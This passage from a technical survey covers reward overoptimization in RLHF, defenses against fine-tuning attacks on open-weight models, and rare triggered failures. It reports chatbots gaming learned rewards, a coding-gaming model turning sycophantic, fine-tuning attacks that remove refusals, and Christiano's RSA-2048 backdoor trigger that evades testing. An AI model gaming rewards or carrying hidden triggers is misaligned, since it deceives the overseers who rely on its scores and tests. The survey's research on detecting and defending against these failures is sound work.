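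Jackson and colleagues did not test ATAC or RAMBO, so their results support simple caution but don't show that it beats an adversary under equal tuning. The same applies to *ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026), which modernized ReBRAC's networks and training. It averaged 74.8 across ten categories of a newer benchmark, compared with 52.3 for the next-best method. For a developer starting today, a well-tuned penalty on unfamiliar actions is the sensible default, and an adversary should replace it only if it performs better with the same tuning budget.

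Pessimism about untried actions gives limited protection if the environment later changes, because it can't supply information missing from the data. For example, a dataset recorded entirely on dry floors contains little information about ice. When Chen and colleagues disturbed the environment after offline training, most robust methods scored about the same as the algorithms they were built on. The strongest, RORL, combines pessimistic value estimates with a penalty that keeps decisions steady when sensor readings change slightly, without training an adversary.

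## Caution about a learned reward

The offline datasets in the previous section recorded a true reward for every action, but chatbot developers rarely have such a record. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the chatbot is trained to raise the reward model's score. Training then favors replies that the reward model overrates, much as an offline robot drifts toward actions whose value it overestimates. Overoptimization happens when the score keeps rising while the replies get worse.

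### The rise and fall of true quality

Measuring overoptimization with human judges would take an enormous number of comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of the judges. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized chatbots against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores.

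They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself. In both cases they measured how far the replies had moved from the original model's by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new policy's replies, where π_ref is the original model. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed

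$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls to zero at d = 5, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

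Larger proxies and more data both helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 work did not find a clean scaling law for the amount of preference data.

The fall in true quality suggests that the replies with the largest proxy errors are also bad replies. Random noise in the proxy can't explain it. If true quality and the proxy's error were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of true quality on average, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but wouldn't fall.

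In these experiments, a KL penalty for moving away from the original model worked like early stopping, because with or without the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same reinforcement-learning formula fits chatbots trained directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

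### The least favorable reward

A finite set of comparisons is compatible with many reward functions. The adversarial remedy is to choose the policy that does best under the least favorable of them. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, write this as

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big]-\eta\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+L_D(r)\Big\}$$

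Here x is a prompt, a is a reply from the policy π, and b is a reply from a fixed baseline policy. The adversary picks the reward function r. It tries to make the policy's replies look worse than the baseline's, but L_D(r) charges it for contradicting the human judgments:

$$L_D(r) = -\,\text{average of}\;\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where people preferred reply y_w to y_l, and σ is again the logistic function. A larger η lets the adversary stray further from the data. The baseline reply b is there because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every reply would leave every predicted preference unchanged.

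Solving the min-max problem directly would mean retraining a reward model against the chatbot throughout the run. Liu and colleagues remove that inner loop in four steps.

If the set of reward functions is compact and the objective is suitably convex over it, swapping the order of the max and min does not change the problem's value. The KL term makes the best policy for each reward function unique, so the policy that solves the swapped problem also solves the original.

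**Solve for the policy.** Now the reward function comes first and the policy responds to it. The best response has a known formula:

$$\pi_r(a\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)}$$

Z_r(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, suppose the original model gives two replies equal probability. If their rewards are 1 and 0 and β = 0.5, the higher-reward reply's probability rises from 50% to 88%. The policy's expected reward minus its KL penalty equals β log Z_r(x).

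**Write the reward in terms of the policy.** Rearranging the formula gives

$$r(x,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}+\beta\log Z_r(x)$$

**Substitute.** In L_D, the Z terms cancel because only differences in reward matter. In the rest of the objective, −r(x,b) + β log Z_r(x) becomes −β log π_r(b | x) plus a constant. What remains is an ordinary loss for the chatbot's parameters θ:

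$$-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(b\mid x)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_D\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The first term is an imitation loss, which trains the chatbot to reproduce the baseline's replies. The second is direct preference optimization (DPO), the same kind of loss that AdvGame's defender minimizes. As with the lasso, a fixed term replaces the adversary. Liu and colleagues use the preferred replies in the dataset as the baseline, so a developer only has to add standard supervised training to DPO.

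### Three possible replies

A small example from Liu and colleagues shows what the imitation term does. It has three possible replies and a dataset with one comparison, in which someone preferred reply A to reply B.

| | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Original model | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.675 |
| A policy that minimizes the preference loss | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |
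| Policy that minimizes the combined loss | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The original model gives A and B equal probability, so the preference loss here is log(1 + (π(B)/π(A))^β). It is lowest when B has zero probability, however the rest is divided between A and C. A policy that never gives B but gives the worthless reply C half the time, or even 99% of the time, therefore minimizes the loss despite being worse than the original model.

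The max-min objective rules this out because no comparison involves C, so the adversary can lower C's reward without fitting the data any worse. The imitation term has the same effect by rewarding probability on A. But imitation alone would also have found the best policy here, so the example doesn't show that the combination beats plain supervised training.

### Coverage and measured gains

Liu and colleagues' guarantee compares the trained chatbot with any target policy that the data cover well. To measure coverage, they take the reward error on the target policy's replies, relative to the baseline's, and divide it by the root-mean-square error on the dataset's own comparisons. The coverage coefficient C is the largest such ratio for any reward function in the class. If a reward function can be off by 0.1 on the dataset and 0.5 on the target's replies, C is at least 5. With N comparisons,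 the main term of the bound on the shortfall in true reward is proportional to

$$\frac{C^2+1}{\sqrt N}$$

Raising C from 1 to 5 makes this term 13 times larger, and offsetting that would take 169 times as many comparisons. The main advantage of pessimism is that the data don't have to cover bad replies. For rewards between 0 and R, the bound also contains a factor of (1 + e^R)², which is about 22,000 when R = 5. The theorem is therefore better evidence of how the error shrinks than of how much data a developer needs.

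In the experiments, Liu and colleagues trained two chatbots of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and the other on Gemma.

| Test | Original | DPO | DPO plus imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score out of 10, Mistral | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| MT-Bench score out of 10, Gemma | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length, Mistral | 7.19% | 21.15% | 23.28% |
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length, Gemma | 8.35% | 15.36% | 15.51% |

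The combined loss was better every time, but usually not by much. On 150 prompts, GPT-4 preferred the combined loss's replies to DPO's 56% of the time for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. Both figures are close enough to 50% that the difference could be due to chance. The imitation term also reduced a known side effect of DPO, in which the probability of the preferred replies falls during training. The comparison doesn't include a chatbot trained against a live adversarial reward function, so it can't show how much of the max-min objective's benefit the fixed loss captures.

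### When the swap is not allowed

The derivation works only if the order of play doesn't matter. It mattered in the (x − y)² game, and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) proves that it can matter here too.

In their example, the original model gives a decent reply, worth 0.5, half the time. It rarely gives replies A and B, and its remaining replies are worth 0. The developer considers only two reward functions. In the true one, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, and in the other these values are swapped. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 0.5% and the developer collects 100 comparisons. There is a 13% chance that none of them involves A or B, in which case both reward functions fit the data equally well.

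Under max-min, the policy has to do well under both functions, so it gives the decent reply. Under min-max, the reward function comes first, and the two are tied. If the tie breaks the wrong way, the policy chases B. With β = 0.1, the average true rewards are:

| Method | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.26 |
| Min-max, or the combined loss derived from it | 0.20 |
| Max-min | 0.50 |
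| KL plus chi-squared penalty, with the wrong reward function | 0.47 |

The fixed loss can therefore do worse than no training even when the adversarial objective works almost perfectly. Tuning β helps only partly, since the best possible value raises the result from 0.20 to 0.42.

If the developer's set also included the average of the two reward functions, the swap would be valid and the combined loss would select that average. Neural reward models of a fixed size don't form a convex set, so the theorem doesn't cover them. A large network might still closely approximate such averages, and it is unclear how much the gap matters for real chatbots.

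### Chi-squared penalties

The last row of the table uses Huang and colleagues' own remedy, which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The chi-squared divergence is

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\right)^2\right]$$

It grows with the square of the probability ratio, while KL grows only with its logarithm. Suppose training raises the probability of a rare reply to 10%:

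| Original probability | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 4.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.06 | 5,000 |

People have probably never judged the one-in-a-million reply, so its score is little more than a guess. The KL divergence is only about three times as high for it, while the chi-squared divergence is about a thousand times as high. Huang and colleagues prove that the reward model's average error on a new policy's replies is at most on the order of

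$$\sqrt{(1+D_{\chi^2})\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where ε is its root-mean-square error on the original model's replies. The penalty therefore tracks how far the reward model can be trusted, and no inner loop is needed to compute it.

The method changes one line of DPO, replacing log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio π/π_ref. Huang and colleagues tested it by training a model with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred that model's summaries to a baseline's.

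| β | Passes through the data | DPO | With chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

The two methods perform equally well at the usual setting (top row), but the penalty makes poor settings much less damaging. This is valuable when a developer can't measure true quality well enough to tune β or to know when to stop.

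The guarantee assumes that each reply has a single underlying score, but human preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Huang and colleagues prove that in such cases a fixed dataset can leave any algorithm with a constant error, however large the dataset is and even if it covers the best policy well. The error remains because the dataset lacks information about how other replies would fare against that policy.

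### Several reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust replies on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the minimum, or by taking the mean minus a multiple of the variance. For two made-up replies, with a multiple of 0.5:

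| Reply | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Discounted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Overrated by one model | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Taking the minimum over five reward functions is a max-min objective with an uncertainty set small enough to check in full. It is stricter than Liu and colleagues' version because the adversary can choose a different reward function for each reply.

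Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of people and mislabeled 25% of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, both cautious scores prevented overoptimization up to n = 12,500, and final quality was about 75% higher than with a single reward model. Using the plain mean still led to overoptimization. With reinforcement learning, the cautious scores had to be combined with a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A KL penalty alone required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered quality.

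Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They used human judgments for two of their three tasks. For each task and each of three model sizes, they fine-tuned five pretrained models five times each, producing 25 reward models. Models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data; the largest summarization models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 replies was best.

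Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same replies, so ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds of ensemble outperformed single reward models, but neither stopped all the exploits. Chatbots trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and summarizers wrote summaries that were too short when trained for factual accuracy and too wordy when trained for general quality.

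Ensembles fail in these cases because the members share the error. Suppose all five models score a formulaic reply 2 points too high, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging shrinks the independent errors but leaves the 2 points. The minimum of the five scores is still about 1.4 points too high on average. The variance penalty is small because the models agree. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the resulting policy converges to the optimal policy for the biased average reward.

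Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead puts several small output layers on one shared network and takes the minimum of their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that these layers would share many errors. They also found the minimum worse than other ways of combining scores, while the 2024 paper recommends it, so the best rule probably depends on the setup.

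*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) avoids ensembles by estimating uncertainty from a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues caution that optimizing against the worst-case reward in a calculated uncertainty set accounts for having too few comparisons, but not for flaws inherited from pretraining. This objection applies to adversarial methods as much as to fixed penalties, because if every reward function in the set overrates formulaic replies, the worst-case one does too.

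### Rare, enormous errors

A KL penalty limits the average departure from the original model, so a policy can still exploit rare errors in the learned reward if they are large enough. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme score falls more slowly than any exponential. For such rewards, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

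Suppose the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ on the original model's replies. A policy can raise its average score by 10 in either of these ways:

| Errors it seeks out | How often it produces them | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | Once in 150 replies | 0.10 |
| Above 100,000 | Once in 15,000 replies | 0.0016 |

In the second row, 14,999 of every 15,000 replies are only as good as before, so the huge rise in score brings almost no true gain. If the probability were instead e^(−t), a light tail, no policy could gain 10 points with a KL divergence below 7.6.

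Kwa and colleagues proved the opposite for light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality. In that case, if quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises it without limit. The proof requires independence, which they think doesn't hold for real reward models, and that would explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models. The smaller model's scores on random text looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, as did the scores of the larger one, Starling 7B, on a chatbot's replies. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. A chatbot that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only 0.026 points. This is good evidence that these two models don't have the catastrophic problem, at least within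 reach of that search. It is weaker evidence about other rewards, such as trading profits, which are known to be heavy-tailed.

Capping the reward removes heavy tails, but it can also erase differences that matter. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Staying close to an uncertain imitator

The original model in a KL penalty is usually a language model trained to predict human text. Developers hope that a trained model that stays close to it will behave like a trustworthy person. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) show why it may not in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

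Suppose a trusted person would never take some action, but the imitator has too little evidence to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. The KL divergence between the person and the imitator is only 0.01. A policy that copies the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from it, yet takes the forbidden action 1% of the time. A policy that always takes the action has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, so a limit of 5 on the total divergence allows it. Raising the KL penalty can make the action less attractive, but the penalty is the same whether the 1% reflects what people do or the imitator's lack of evidence. A chi-squared penalty has the same problem, although it would be 49.5 for the policy that always takes the action.

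Cohen and colleagues extend this to an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behavior and favors short ones. One explanation is that people behave as they always have until some new event occurs, then do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. If this takes 20 more bits to write as a program than the ordinary explanation, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the weight. Past data can't lower this fraction, because the two explanations agree about everything so far. Once the event occurs, a policy can follow the second explanation with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

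Real language models are not ideal imitators of this kind. But when Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with a KL penalty toward Mixtral-8x7B, training exploited the base model's tendency to leave some probability on simple behavior. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They propose using an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The theory supports this, but no one can yet run the exact method, and they had no practical approximation to test.

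### Searching for a reward model's mistakes

More recent work brings back the search, with the reward model as the defender and an attacker that searches for replies it overrates. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find such replies and adds them to the reward model's training data. The resulting reward models were harder to exploit, and training with them produced better chatbots. This search can find errors that all the members of an ensemble share, provided something other than the reward model can identify a bad reply.

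*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained Llama chatbots with 3 and 8 billion parameters against ordinary and adversarially trained reward models, at two KL penalty strengths. Chatbots trained with the adversarially trained reward models tended to stay closer to the original model, and a language-model judge preferred their replies. Increasing adversarial training beyond a medium amount did not significantly increase that preference. Since both groups had KL penalties, adversarial training seems to provide a benefit that the penalty doesn't, but the result doesn't show that it would beat a chi-squared penalty or a diverse ensemble.

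*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward model frozen and trains two other models. One searches for replies that exploit the reward model, and the other learns to recognize exploitation from the reward model's internal activity. A model trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, although it was not rewarded for flattery. A detector trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others, which matters because developers can't list every exploit in advance.

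A stronger penalty or a diverse ensemble is a reasonable default for a developer with a fixed set of comparisons, because the evidence that a live adversarial reward function does better is still mostly theoretical. Adversarial search is easier to justify when the developer can also get new judgments on what it finds. Huang and colleagues note that collecting feedback during training reduces overoptimization, since it shows how people rate the replies the chatbot has started to give, information that a penalty computed from the old comparisons can't provide.

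## Defending open models against retraining

A developer who runs a chatbot on its own computers can keep collecting judgments and correcting the model, but publishing the weights ends that control. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open model with over 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the copies. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune it, which can make it stop refusing requests.

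The adversary's move is therefore a whole training run. In slightly simplified notation, Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2026), in *AntiDote*, write the defender's problem as

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\; L_{\text{harm}}(A(\theta)) \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{ability}}(\theta)\le c$$

Here A is a training run that starts from the weights θ and returns altered ones, and 𝒜 is the set of runs the attacker might try. The condition on ability rules out overwriting the weights with noise, which would resist every attack but leave the model useless. No safeguard can withstand unlimited retraining, since an attacker with enough data and compute could train a dangerous model from scratch, so the realistic aim is to increase the data and compute an attack requires.

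### Simulating the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, put a simulated fine-tuning attack inside the training loop. Their method, TAR, works as follows when the aim is to suppress dangerous knowledge:

1. Install an ordinary safeguard by pushing the model's activations on hazardous text toward random vectors.
2. Copy the weights and fine-tune the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps.
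3. At several points in that run, measure the entropy of the copy's predictions on other hazardous text. High entropy means that the copy is still guessing.
4. Compute the gradient that would raise this entropy, and apply it to the original weights.
5. In the same update, train the original on ordinary text and keep its activations there close to their earlier values.
6. Discard the copy and start again from step 2, for 750 rounds.

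The choice of entropy matters because when Tamirisa and colleagues instead trained the model to maximize the attacker's own loss, that loss rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell as usual. TAR also averages over several kinds of simulated attack, whereas the formula above takes the worst one.

### The gradient of a training run

Step 4 hides a difficult calculation, because changing the original weights also changes the course of the attack. If the attack is a single step with learning rate α, then θ′ = θ − α∇L_att(θ), and the exact gradient is

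$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{TR}}(\theta') = (I-\alpha H)\,\nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta')$$

L_att is the attacker's loss, L_TR is the defender's loss after the attack, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_att. The gradient of L_TR through the attack includes a factor containing H for each attack step, so a 64-step attack contributes 64 factors. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, and methods that avoid constructing H in full still have to backpropagate through the entire attack.

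TAR replaces every factor with the identity matrix, so it treats the attack's change to the weights as a constant. Danskin's theorem would justify this if the attack were the worst change in a fixed set, but the simulated attack stops after 64 steps and minimizes a different loss from the one the defender measures.

TAR's approximation treats any difference in the starting weights as fully surviving the attack. This is nearly true in directions where α times the curvature is 0.001, because 94% of the difference remains after 64 attack steps. But the error is large where the product is 0.1, because each step keeps only 90% of the difference and about 0.1% remains after 64 steps. TAR can therefore optimize for weight changes that a real attack would quickly erase.

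Even with the approximation, 750 updates require 48,000 simulated attack steps. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight high-end chips to train one 8-billion-parameter model.

They tested it on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The table gives average accuracy after up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. RMU is a static proxy that scrambles activations on hazardous text without simulating an attack.

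| Subject | No defense | RMU | TAR | RMU's share of TAR's gain | General knowledge, before and after TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 16% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 9% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 24% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

Judging by these figures, the simulated attack provides most of the protection but lowers general knowledge scores by about 11 points. The protection also depends on which attacks the simulation includes. One kind of attack raised biosecurity accuracy to 58.7% when Tamirisa and colleagues left it out of training, but to only 29.7% when they included it.

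### A learned generator of weight changes

AntiDote replaces the simulated training run with a second network, which takes the model's activations on a harmful prompt and directly outputs a change to the weights. The change is low-rank, meaning it is the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a rank-16 change takes about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million for an unrestricted one.

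The generator and the defender train in turns. The generator learns to make the altered model prefer harmful replies, then the defender learns to prefer safe replies with the alteration in place. Gradients through the generator are exact, so this method needs no approximation like TAR's. The defender also trains on ordinary tasks without the alteration, so the attack doesn't distort that part of its training.

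Sanyal and colleagues then fine-tuned defended models on data that was one-fifth harmful. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe replies 38.1% of the time after ordinary safety training, 28.5% with TAR and 5.9% with AntiDote, with no loss of accuracy on the ordinary task. But Booster, an earlier defense built on a gradient penalty, lowered the rate to 8.8%, achieving 91% of AntiDote's reduction. AntiDote's generator is also only a stand-in for an attacker, and a real fine-tuning run can change the weights in ways the generator never produces.

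### Independent tests

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested TAR and one other defense using the kinds of attack that the developers had claimed these defenses could resist. Small changes in the attack setup, and even chance variation between repeated runs, could undo the claimed protection. Three attacks on TAR's biosecurity model each restored accuracy to over 60% in their best run, although TAR's developers had reported that two of them failed completely.

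Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the discrepancy to a software bug that made the test attacks too similar to the training attacks. Their corrected results show consistent protection for 500 steps of fine-tuning and variable protection at 1,000.

The retest also found much more damage to general ability. Accuracy fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on math word problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on coding problems. The model often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

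*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, testing 21 open models and tuning each attack separately for each model. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general exam, and it rated harmfulness from 0 to 1. Attacks could push every model's harmfulness above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the model it defended scored only about 0.18 on the exam before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

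Booster barely helped against full-strength attacks. Against a much weaker attack, a tuned version cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model. Hossain and colleagues did not test AntiDote, but Booster's failure is a reason to doubt it, since Booster had nearly matched AntiDote in Sanyal and colleagues' test. The attack in that test may have been too mild to distinguish a durable defense from a fragile one.

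### Removing the knowledge before training

The static alternative is to keep dangerous material out of the pretraining data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a keyword list to flag documents that might concern biological threats. The stricter filter removed them all, about 8% of pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

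The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the post-training defenses withstood. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on harmless text soon undid circuit breakers, but it did not bring back the knowledge that filtering had removed.

Three hundred million tokens is only 0.05% of the pretraining data, and the attack ran for about 17 hours on two chips. Attackers may find good data harder to get than compute. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create and cover only fairly harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material.

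Filtering fails when the prompt contains the missing information. The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when given a passage that contained the answer, because they could still read and reason. Adding circuit breakers reduced this, but every defense failed when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the passage. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends combining filtering with other defenses, though it ranks filtering among the most durable.

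### Why the static method can last longer

TAR trains against 64-step attacks, but a real attacker can run thousands of steps with different settings. Filtering requires no guess about the attacker's settings, because it removes the knowledge the attack would recover. The attacker then has to teach the model the subject. If a model has only learned to hide its knowledge, very little retraining may be enough to recover it. Qi and colleagues found signs of hidden knowledge in an early TAR model, which scored about 25% on biosecurity questions in the standard format but over 45% in another.

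The evidence that filtering beats TAR is indirect. O'Brien and colleagues didn't compare filtering with TAR because TAR takes a lot of compute and is delicate to train. They compared it with circuit breakers plus latent adversarial training, which they consider similar. Until someone tests filtering and TAR on the same model, nobody can calculate what fraction of TAR's robustness gain filtering achieves.

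Slow relearning doesn't prove that knowledge is absent, either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that even perfect filtering does not determine how fast a model learns later. For example, if two weights multiply each other, making one ten times larger and the other ten times smaller leaves the output unchanged but changes how far each gradient step moves that output. In the paper's experiments, rewriting the weights without changing what the model computes made an unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model relearn more slowly than a filtered one. Some of the measured resistance may therefore reflect how the weights are arranged.

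### Filtering plus suppression

The documents that filtering removes may also provide further protection. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens. To suppress medical knowledge, they followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This method is still a static proxy because it uses a fixed dataset and doesn't simulate an attack.

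The table shows how many million tokens of medical fine-tuning each model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. Token filtering hides individual medical words and phrases instead of dropping whole documents.

| Parameters | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
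| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression multiplied the required fine-tuning by 20, from about 100,000 tokens with filtering alone to 2.09 million. It had little effect on general text but hurt related biology somewhat more than filtering alone did. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of that model's pretraining data. The 100,000 tokens for filtering alone is far below O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million, partly because the tests differ. A model can get better at predicting medical text by learning its style, which helps less with difficult factual questions. On medical questions, suppression's advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest attack.

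### What a filter cannot remove

Filtering depends on accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of its target documents, but only 44% of what it removed was on target. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise useful documents, so dropping whole documents also discards useful text. Mistakes are also slow to correct, because a developer may not discover them until a long training run is over.

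Even perfect labels would help with only some harms. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the data, such as specialized virology. It works poorly for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, which require no rare facts. Models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to retrain for harm.

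Hacking is a particularly hard case because finding a flaw to exploit it takes much the same skill as finding it to fix it, and both draw on general programming ability. A filter broad enough to prevent hacking would probably make the model a poor programmer. Fraud and manipulation raise the same problem because they rely on ordinary writing and an understanding of people. For such harms, the main decision is whether to release the weights at all. Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged release, in which a developer first offers limited access and, while it can still change its plans, watches how people use the model.

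## Rare failures that a training attacker does not find

Adversarial training can correct only the failures that its attacker finds. Some failures depend on an input that no attacker could produce during training, even when given an exact description of it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an example based on RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has published. In his example, a model behaves well unless its prompt contains those primes. The model can check for them with one multiplication, but an attacker would have to factor the number to produce the trigger. The attacker would find no failures in training, and the model would misbehave once someone published the primes and they appeared in a prompt.

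Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) discusses this case along with simpler triggers, such as a future date. Another trigger is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had in 2019. A proof has existed since November 2026, so a model with that trigger could have passed every test for seven years and then failed.

Static proxies miss these failures too. A dataset of old attacks doesn't contain the trigger, and a gradient penalty measures the loss around ordinary inputs, where the model behaves well.

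Testing is more informative about failures that strike at random. If a model has behaved acceptably n times, and every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, Hubinger calculates the chance of at least one failure in the next m uses as

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

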